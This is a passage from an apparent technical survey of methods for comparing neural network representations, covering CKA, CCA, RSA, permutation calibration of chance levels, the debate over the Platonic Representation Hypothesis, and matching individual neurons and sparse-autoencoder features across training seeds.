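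In the stretched case, neuron matching correctly suggests that the networks have the same features, unit for unit, and CCA correctly suggests that they contain the same information. With CKA, the analyst would report a real but imperfect resemblance and might ask why one network gives so much more weight to the contrast between inputs 3 and 4.

The RSA score is 0 because the stretch has two effects that cancel in the rank correlation. Inputs 1 and 2, which are as far apart as any pair in the original network, become the closest pair, while inputs 3 and 4 remain the farthest apart. If the analyst measured dissimilarity by angle instead of straight-line distance, RSA would be 1, since this stretch doesn't change the angles between the four points. With more inputs, the difference between the two scores would usually be smaller, but an RSA score is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports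 which dissimilarity measure they used.

### Should a measure ignore stretching?

According to Klabunde and colleagues, the main argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer could undo the map without changing the network's behaviour. It seems odd to call two representations different if they differ only in a way the next layer can cancel.

Kornblith and colleagues object that training does not treat such representations as equivalent. In the simple linear case, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what a network learns first. The scale of directions also seems to carry information, because networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the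 example of batch normalisation, a common network operation that amounts to an invertible linear map yet changes the network's behaviour.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the activations for different inputs are linearly independent. For example, a regression on 4,096 units, as in AlexNet's larger layers, with only 1,000 photographs has enough adjustable weights to reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers exactly. Almost any layer of that width, even one with random weights, would appear to predict the other network perfectly. Researchers who use regression therefore need to test the fitted weights on inputs not used in the fitting.

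Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. This is strong evidence that CKA is better for matching layers in networks of that kind, but it doesn't establish that CKA is better in general. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures identified corresponding layers at a reasonable rate, and one version of CCA was among the best.

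CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so a few prominent directions can determine nearly the whole score. Suppose two networks share one feature with a variance of 10, and each also has a feature with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. CKA is then 100/101, or 0.99, although half of each network's features are missing from the other. The average canonical correlation is 0.5, which better reflects how many features they share. In a late layer of the classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues studied, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA score is therefore poor evidence that two networks share a rare or faint feature.

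### Strict and flexible mappings on the same networks

Because the measures ignore different things, applying several of them to the same pair of networks can show how the networks are similar. Kapoor and colleagues did this with copies of four image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19), comparing copies of the same classifier trained with different random seeds. They found the best mapping of each of three kinds: reordering the units, rotating the space, and any linear map. For each mapping, they then measured how well one network's mapped activations correlated with the other's on held-out inputs.

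Agreement was highest in the early layers and declined with depth under all three mappings. Linear maps, which can also stretch and shear the space, did only slightly better than rotations, so most of the difference between two seeds that a linear map could remove was rotation. The dispute about linear maps therefore matters less for networks that differ only in their seed. The same pattern held for small language models from the Pythia family.

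Matching individual units gave lower scores than aligning the networks by rotation, but the scores were still well above chance. To check whether the units' own axes mattered, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network and matched the units again. This should have made no difference if the networks shared only a geometry, with features spread arbitrarily over the units. In ResNet18, the scores for different layers fell from a range of 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation to 0.15 to 0.58 after it. The drop shows some overlap between these networks in which features have their own unit, which is encouraging for researchers who study single units such as curve detectors.

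In vision transformers, the rotation made no detectable difference. Kapoor and colleagues examined only the class token, a vector in which these models collect information about the whole image, so other parts of the model might behave differently. In the class token, though, searching for corresponding units has little advantage over searching for corresponding directions.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared networks at different stages of training. Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training set), long before the networks reached their best accuracy. In the Pythia models, agreement peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens. They conclude that the statistics of the inputs, the architecture and the early course of learning drive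 most of the agreement. They contrast this with the view that networks agree because a hard task has only a few good solutions.

The timing counts against the idea that networks agree only once they approach a final solution. But one pass through ImageNet already includes every labelled training photograph, so the networks had plenty of opportunity to learn from the task in that time. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure when in the first epoch the agreement arose, and that their measures might miss subtle changes later. Trained networks had an average Procrustes score about 145% higher than untrained ones in the first half of the layers and 494% higher in the second half. In the very earliest layers, training changed the score little and sometimes lowered it, because even with random weights these layers compute something close to a linear function of the image. Their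 high agreement is therefore not good evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

All these scores measure geometry at a single layer, and networks can produce the same behaviour with different geometries. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA and a variant of CCA grouped recurrent networks by architecture even when they had learned the same task. This result does not settle whether the networks solved the task in the same way.

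### The answer depends on the inputs

A similarity score always depends partly on the inputs the researcher chose. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of altered images. The early layers of two networks agreed about as well as on the unaltered images, but the later layers agreed less. Agreement in the later layers tended to be lowest on the image sets where the networks made the most mistakes.

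*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) examines the problem on a larger scale, with 64 published vision models and 23 image datasets. The researchers calculated the linear CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, about 2,000 scores per dataset. They then compared the datasets two at a time to see whether the model pairs that were most similar on one were also most similar on the other. The average correlation across all combinations of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

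That is a fairly strong relationship, but the scores on one dataset explain only about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. The paper's conclusion that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another" sounds more pessimistic than the correlation suggests. Both descriptions are defensible, because the values shift a good deal between datasets while the ranking of the pairs is more stable. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave rankings unlike those from most other datasets, so a comparison based on everyday photographs may reveal little about how models represent a tissue sample.

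How well the rankings transferred depended most on the training objective, and less on architecture and model size. The rankings were most stable for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable for models trained to classify labelled images, especially in comparisons with models trained on images and captions together. The image-and-caption models were the most similar to one another, but their rankings transferred less well than those of the self-supervised models.

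The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, which are of little use when a dataset contains other things. This explanation is plausible, but, as is often the case with published models, those with different training objectives also tended to have different training data. For instance, only image-and-caption models had trained on the very largest datasets. The choice of layer may also have affected the results. For self-supervised models, the researchers usually used an averaged layer that may be further from the model's final task than the layers they used for the others.

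Their results also suggest that how alike good models become depends on the dataset. On datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy, and no pair of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs did. A researcher who tested only on flowers could have concluded that high accuracy requires one particular representation.

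### Scoring agreement one input at a time

CKA and the other measures usually produce one number for a whole set of inputs. Two networks might agree closely about most photographs and disagree completely about a few, and that number would hide the disagreement. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) addresses this by placing many models in one shared space and scoring each input separately.

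The method extends Procrustes alignment from two models to many. The researchers give every model the same inputs and pad the narrower representations with zeros so that all have the same width. They average the representations to make a template, rotate each model's representation to fit the template as closely as possible, and average the rotated representations to make a new template. They repeat the last two steps until the template barely changes. The result is a kind of average shape, or *barycentre*, and a rotation for each model.

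They then apply the rotations already found to new inputs. Each input's agreement score is the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) over all pairs of models. Because the rotations are fixed, the score doesn't depend on the other test inputs, only on the input itself, the models in the pool and the inputs used to find the rotations.

They tried this on 21 supervised vision models, from AlexNet to recent transformers. They took one model's vector for a photograph and searched for the nearest of another model's vectors for 5,000 photographs that had not been used for the alignment. The nearest vector belonged to the same photograph between 64% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, whereas guessing would succeed once in 5,000 attempts. But the aligned activations correlated at only about 0.35 to 0.53. Two vectors can be nearest matches and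 still differ considerably, so the success at retrieval doesn't mean that rotation accounts for all the differences between the models.

The models agreed mostly on photographs that were clear, typical examples of their category, and disagreed more often on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Language models agreed most on sentences describing ordinary physical scenes and least on technical text and fragments of web pages. They also agreed more on predictable sentences, but the correlation was weak, at 0.19 after allowing for other properties of the sentences.

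The scores were much the same for pools of convolutional networks and pools of transformers, and for supervised and self-supervised models. In vision, the scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones, so the images and architectures alone don't explain the pattern. Agreement had no significant relationship with how easily people could remember, name or recognise an image, so the pattern may not reflect how people see.

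Saha and colleagues even aligned vision models with language models, using a rotation learned from 800 photographs and their captions. On 200 new pairs, the method found the right photograph for 54.0% of captions, three captions more than CLIP (52.5%), a model trained specifically to match images and text. CLIP was clearly better at finding the right caption for a photograph, at 58.0% against 41.5%. Still, the rotation revealed a good deal of common structure between vision and language models that had been trained separately.

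### Which measure for which question

The choice of measure should follow from what the researcher wants to know, and it is best to make it before seeing the scores.

| Question | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Do individual units correspond? | One-to-one matching, or soft matching for unequal widths | The same features along rotated axes get a low score |
| Do the units' own axes matter? | Matching before and after a random rotation | The answer can differ between architectures |
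| Are the inputs arranged in the same shape? | Procrustes distance | Differences in overall scale count unless removed first |
| Which layers of two networks correspond? | Linear CKA | A few high-variance directions can dominate |
| Do the layers span the same subspace? | CCA | Needs many more inputs than units, and gives faint directions full weight |
| Can one network's activations predict the other's? | Linear regression, tested on new inputs | The answer can differ in the two directions |
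| Do two systems agree on which pairs of inputs are more alike? | RSA | Depends on how the analyst measures dissimilarity |
| Do they agree on each input's closest neighbours? | Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | Says nothing about larger distances |
| On which inputs do many models agree? | Barycentric alignment | Depends on the pool of models and on the inputs used to align them |

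## Correcting similarity scores for chance and model size

Suppose two layers of 768 units each have a linear CKA of 0.43 on 1,000 inputs. Two tables of independent random numbers of that size would score about the same, even though 0.43 looks like a moderate resemblance. At a width of 4,096 units, random numbers would score about 0.80. A researcher therefore can't interpret a similarity score without knowing what unrelated representations would score.

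### Why random numbers score above zero

The chance level follows from applying the formula for CKA to two tables of random numbers, X and Y. Each table has *n* rows (inputs) and *d* columns (units), and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of *d*² squared dot products, one for each pairing of a column of Y with a column of X. Each dot product is a sum of *n* random terms, some positive and some negative. The dot product averages zero, but its square averages about *n*, so the numerator is about *n* × *d*².

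For the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖² adds up the squared dot products between columns of X. Each column's dot product with itself is about *n*, so these *d* terms contribute *d* × *n*². The roughly *d*² dot products between different columns have squares that average *n*, and they contribute another *n* × *d*². The total is *n* × *d* × (*n* + *d*). Y gives the same total, so the whole denominator, ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖, is also about *n* × *d* × (*n* + *d*). Dividing gives

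chance CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level. If two representations are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in one are effectively a random draw from the other *n* − 1 inputs, so on average a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of them will also be its neighbours in the second.

| Width *d* | Inputs *n* | Chance level of linear CKA | Chance level of the neighbour score, *k* = 10 |
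|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

Gröger and colleagues prove the result for the neighbour score and, for CKA, an exact version of the numerator. They point out that a researcher can keep *k* the same in every comparison, but the architecture fixes *d*. Comparing small models with large ones by raw CKA therefore mixes any real change in similarity with a change in the chance level. Using more inputs lowers the chance level, but at a width of 4,096 it would take about 78,000 inputs to bring it down to 0.05.

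Unlike independent draws from a bell curve, real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The chance level then depends on the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. A layer with 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance level of only about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs. The table shows what can happen, but the actual chance level has to be calculated from the networks' own activations.

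Width also inflates the score of networks that really are similar. Suppose two networks would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. On 1,000 inputs, the same approximation gives a score of about 0.58 at a width of 768 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple case of this kind that the score approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the true similarity is.

In simulations with random data, Procrustes similarity rose with width, much as CKA did, while RSA stayed near zero. The average canonical correlation peaked when the width was about equal to the number of inputs.

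### Why deeper models have an advantage

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. If the scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the deeper networks' real advantage is smaller, but they still have more chances to get a high score by luck.

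Gröger and colleagues checked this with pairs of artificial models whose layers were all independent noise. The highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best score did not solve the problem, because this still selects the best of many scores.

### Calibration by shuffling

Their correction estimates the chance level from the activations themselves, using a *permutation null*. This is the set of scores that result from shuffling which input's activations in one network are paired with which input's activations in the other. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the networks but preserves each network's activations, including their width and prominent directions.

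1. Choose the statistic to report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, and calculate it for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Put the second network's inputs in a random order, using the same order for all its layers, and recalculate the whole statistic, including the search for the best layers.
3. Repeat this with new random orders. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold that cuts off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom.
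5. Calculate the p-value: one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, divided by 201.
6. Rescale the score with the formula (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and set it to zero if the result is negative.

A perfect match still scores 1 after rescaling, while anything at or below the threshold scores 0. If the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time.

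Suppose two networks of width 768 have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.44. Their calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.29. Suppose another two, of width 4,096, have a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81. Their calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.21. The wider pair has a much higher CKA but a slightly lower calibrated score.

Only the calibrated score indicates how far a resemblance exceeds chance. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005, and both a faint resemblance and a near-perfect one may reach that minimum.

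The method assumes that any ordering of the inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. This is false for frames from the same video, for example, because they resemble each other. The researcher then has to restrict the shuffling, perhaps by moving whole videos instead of single frames.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

This correction changed a prominent debate about whether representations converge as networks become more capable. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that they do, even if one network learned from images and another from text. For their main evidence, they gave vision models a set of images and language models the matching captions, then compared which items were neighbours in each model's representations. The neighbours overlapped more when the language model was better.

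Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, making 204 pairs, and took each pair's best score over all layers. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
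| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that width and depth produced most of the apparent convergence in global measures, which use the distances or similarities between all pairs of inputs. After calibration, networks still agreed about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far away those neighbours were. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances fell to about zero. They therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. A smaller test with video models and language models gave a similar result.

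The networks do have some global similarity, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on the global measures as well as the local ones. The increase in global similarity with capability largely disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse.

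The original hypothesis may also have depended less on global measures than the debate suggests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA. This is compatible with a raw correlation of 0.86 if CKA rises steadily but only slightly, because correlation does not measure a trend's steepness.

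*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from EPFL, where Brbić works, reports that her team contacted the original authors before publication. She called their response "very constructive", but that is her description, and it doesn't show whether they accept the narrower hypothesis.

### Is the contrast really between local and global?

The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison therefore can't show which of these differences matters.

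Separating them required a global measure that ignores exact distances. The researchers used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. A tree for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same kind of data, again with 204 pairs of models, the score calibrated by shuffling generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

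They then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared neighbour or link counted fully only if its length was the same in both networks after adjusting for overall scale. A tolerance setting controlled how quickly a mismatch reduced its weight. For a 10% difference in length, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.01.

| Tolerance | Share of the neighbour score remaining | Share of the tree score remaining |
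|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance can only lower the weights, so some decline was inevitable. The increase with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

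The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats a neighbour score with *k* = 1, which would explain the correlation of 0.968. The networks shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size for these links.

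Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend really disappeared, objecting to the use of the best layers. Suppose that one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.62 and a chance level of 0.58. The highest real score is 0.62 and the highest shuffled score is about 0.58, so the calibrated score is about 0.10. Calibrating the first pair alone would give about 0.56. A layer with a high effective dimension can thus raise the threshold for the whole comparison and hide strong agreement elsewhere.

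For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. One of Gröger and colleagues' own results seems to fit this objection. Calibration removed the whole trend in bias-corrected CKA, which already allows for width, so the correction for searching over layers was presumably responsible. Global convergence is therefore unresolved, and a researcher who calibrates a maximum should also report scores for some layers chosen in advance.

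### A possible reason for the contrast

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why neighbours might agree when distances don't. They suppose that each input has a few attributes from a long list. A photograph might have "dog", "grass" and "running". A network represents the photograph as a weighted sum of directions, one per attribute, plus some noise. The photograph's attributes are the same for every network, but the directions, weights and noise differ.

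If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between two inputs is approximately

the sum, over the attributes they share, of (weight in input 1) × (weight in input 2)

plus errors from overlapping directions and from noise. Two inputs with many attributes in common will be close together in any network where those errors are small. But the exact distance depends on the weights, and a network trained to label objects may give "dog" much more weight than one trained to predict missing patches of an image. The neighbours can then agree while the overall geometry differs.

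They tested parts of this account by training a sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations from vision models, language models, text-embedding models and models trained on both images and text. Pairs of models usually agreed more about the ten nearest neighbours when compared by the extracted features than by the original activations, especially when one was an image model and the other a text model. This is what one would expect if the autoencoders recovered shared attributes and discarded some of what was peculiar to each model. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that handled the same kind of data.

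The noise part of the account predicts that models will agree more on inputs that are common in the training data. The researchers used lists of English words and found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about frequent words. As words became rarer, agreement fell roughly in line with one divided by the square root of their frequency, which is how statistical estimates usually lose precision as data becomes scarcer. The pattern held when they used only words that were a single token in every model, or only words of one type, such as nouns.

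These results support the account but don't establish it. The mathematics allows global geometry to differ between networks with the same neighbours but doesn't require it. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders can introduce artefacts of their own.

Bangachev and colleagues also suggest that some of the effect of width is real. A wider layer has room for directions that overlap less, which would make its similarities more accurate. This effect and the chance effect may both be present. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from the same family on 1,024 images, the threshold obtained by shuffling inputs rose with width (correlation 0.88). Shared attributes can't explain that rise, because shuffled inputs no longer correspond. But calibration does not explain why the remaining agreement grows.

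### Larger test sets and newer models

Even the neighbour trend depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison from 1,024 image–caption pairs to a million, and the relationship between language performance and neighbour agreement weakened as the set grew.

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, but among a million they are the closest 0.001%. With *k* fixed, a larger set therefore tests much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains at least part of the fall in agreement, and found that scores stayed nearly stable when *k* grew in proportion to the test set. Fixing *k* and scaling it are both valid, but two studies that report "neighbour agreement at *k* = 10" may have measured different things if their test sets differ in size.

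Caption quality also affects these comparisons. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models, including newer families, with a recent vision model. The researchers correlated neighbour agreement with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and calibration did not change the higher figure. The correlation was still 0.59 after another model had shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the difference.

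The type of capability also mattered. With the detailed captions, agreement correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, but did not correlate significantly with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The claim that more capable models converge is therefore too broad, and the evidence for it is stronger for capabilities that draw on knowledge of the world that images also contain.

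### What shuffling cannot remove

Two networks may agree far more than chance because some inputs are obviously alike. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 50 from each of 20 places, and the light in each place has its own colour. Two networks respond only to this colour and arrange the photographs from each place at random. An input's ten nearest neighbours then always come from the 49 other photographs of the same place, so the networks share 10/49 of them on average, a score of 0.20. Shuffling all the photographs gives a chance level of 0.01. The agreement is highly statistically significant, although neither network has learned anything about the contents of the photographs.

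Shuffling breaks the link between an input's representations in the two networks. This also removes similarity that was already present in the inputs, so the calibrated score counts that similarity as agreement. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the groups and common backgrounds of real photographs.

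A researcher who knows about the groups can shuffle only within them. In the example, photographs would swap places only with others from the same location, the shuffled scores would also average 0.20, and the apparent agreement would disappear. For less obvious structure, Gröger and colleagues cite a regression method by Cui and colleagues. It predicts the similarities within each network from the similarities between the raw inputs, then compares what the prediction leaves unexplained.

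Some similarity that comes from the inputs is not an artefact. According to the Platonic hypothesis, networks converge because their inputs reflect the same world. Measuring how much of the agreement a network had to learn requires baselines besides the shuffle.

### The baselines a comparison needs

| Baseline | How to obtain it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Replace one network's activations with random numbers of the same dimensions | The score that the measure and the software give when there is no structure at all |
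| Shuffled pairing | Shuffle the inputs of one network and repeat the whole analysis | Chance agreement for these particular activations |
| Raw pixels or tokens | Treat the pixel values, or counts of each token, as a representation and compare it with each network | Similarity already visible in the inputs |
| Untrained networks | Give the same architectures random weights and compare them on the same inputs | Agreement due to the inputs and the architecture without learning |
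| Stability ceiling | Analyse one network twice, varying whatever the analysis leaves to chance | The most agreement that two different networks could be expected to reach |

Random noise is the easiest baseline and is mainly useful for catching mistakes. For example, a regression that predicts random numbers well on new inputs must contain an error. Noise lacks the uneven variance of real activations, so it can't replace shuffling.

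Untrained networks are a stricter baseline than raw pixels because an architecture can bring out structure in an image even without training. A convolutional network with random weights still combines neighbouring pixels, which may make photographs with similar textures look alike. Kapoor and colleagues found that training barely changed the agreement between the earliest layers, so this baseline should be calculated separately for each layer. Researchers should also use several untrained networks, because one random draw of weights may be unusual.

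The stability ceiling is useful when the analysis includes a source of variation that should not affect the conclusion. Without one, running the same network twice on identical inputs gives a perfect score with most measures. Researchers comparing features from sparse autoencoders can train two autoencoders on the same network from different seeds. Those comparing images with captions can give one language model two different captions for each image. If the model's neighbours under the two sets of captions overlap by only 60%, a score of 0.30 against a vision model is half of what anyone could reasonably expect.

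With a floor and a ceiling, the researcher can also calculate how far a score lies between them. Suppose two trained networks have a neighbour score of 0.30, their untrained versions score 0.12 and the ceiling is 0.60. With the untrained score as the floor, the trained score is (0.30 − 0.12)/(0.60 − 0.12), or 38%, of the way to the ceiling. The figure would be 49% if she used only the shuffled level of 0.01 as the floor. This is a rough summary because similarity from different sources doesn't simply add up, so the separate scores should appear next to it.

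Pairs of models whose relationship is known can provide further reference points. Herbst and colleagues compared their separately trained vision and language models with models trained specifically to match images and text. On two sets of captioned photographs, the separately trained pairs had neighbour scores above 0.3, higher than those of two well-known matching models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, but lower than that of a newer one, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. A score of 0.3 is far above chance, but well below the score of about 0.5 reached by pairs of vision models or pairs of language models.

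## Matching individual features across networks

A similarity score for a whole layer can't show which features two networks share. Two networks with a neighbour score of 0.3 may both have a curve detector, or only one may. To find out, a researcher has to look for a counterpart to each feature in the other network.

### The matching procedure

The basic method has changed little since Li and colleagues used it in 2015.

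1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activations.
2. Calculate the correlation between every unit in network A and every unit in network B. The result is a table with a row for each unit in A and a column for each unit in B.
3. Choose a partner for each unit in A. *Best match* takes the highest correlation in each row, so several units in A may have the same partner. *One-to-one assignment* uses each unit only once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.
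4. Set a threshold and count the pairs above it.
5. Repeat the matching on a baseline that lacks the correspondence in question, and compare the results.

Best match and one-to-one assignment can disagree even when each network has only three units.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, so every unit in A has a counterpart at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one assignment can use B1 only once. The highest total it can reach is 2.00, by pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. (Pairing A2 with B1 and A1 with B3 instead would lower the total to 1.85.) The correlation between A2 and B3 is only 0.20, so only two of the three units in A have a counterpart. The result also depends on the direction of the search, since best match starting from B finds no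 good partner for B3, whose highest correlation is 0.25.

Both answers are correct, because network A has two similar units where B has one, and B has a unit unlike anything in A. Li and colleagues suspected that a similar mismatch explained the worst pairs in their one-to-one assignments. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, the sixth unit is paired with an almost unrelated one. Best match is therefore better for testing whether a feature exists anywhere in the other network, while one-to-one assignment is better for testing whether the two networks have the same features in the same numbers.

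The baseline is necessary because the best of many correlations can be high by chance. If a network had about 100,000 units whose activations were unrelated to A's and followed a bell curve, the best match for a unit in A would have a correlation of about 0.14 on 1,000 inputs. Rarely active units can correlate much more strongly by chance. Using millions of inputs removes nearly all of these chance correlations, but two units may still correlate because both respond to something as common as the start of a text.

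### Neurons that recur across seeds

In the first layer of Li and colleagues' image classifiers, the correlation between a unit and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. The two ways of choosing partners gave the same result for most units, especially those with high correlations. The average correlation was highest in the first and fifth layers and lowest in the fourth.

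Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied best match to copies of GPT-2 trained from five random seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. As a baseline, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and looked for the best match among the resulting directions. A neuron's *excess correlation* is the average, over the other copies, of

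(highest correlation with any neuron) − (highest correlation with any rotated direction)

Like Kapoor and colleagues' random rotation, this baseline isolates how much the neurons' own axes matter.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but reached 4.16% in the small GPT-2. A neuron that had a good match in one copy usually had one in all of them, so the matches were not chance pairings between two models. The universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single feature. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

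Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small model through training, again with five seeds but only 5 million tokens. They counted the neurons whose excess correlation passed each of three thresholds.

| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
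| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Universal neurons thus appeared early, and more than 80% of them still qualified at later checkpoints. Disabling them also disrupted the models' predictions far more than disabling all the other neurons did. But the share of neurons that count as universal depends more on the threshold than on training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share nearly fivefold, while tripling the training raises it by about a fifth. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, so a percentage of universal neurons means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

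At a threshold of 0.5, only a small minority of neurons recurred, even though the models in each comparison had the same architecture and training data. The models may still have shared many features, along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

### The artefact that sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find such directions. They rewrite a layer's activations as

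activations ≈ constant + Σₖ (activation of latent *k*) × (direction of latent *k*)

A *latent* is one entry in the learned dictionary, and only a small share of latents are active on any one input. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers can match latents instead of neurons. However, an autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two dictionaries may differ even when they are learned from the same network.

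In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much features differ between autoencoders trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. Because the autoencoders were trained on the same network, the researchers could compare the latents' directions without calculating correlations over inputs. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

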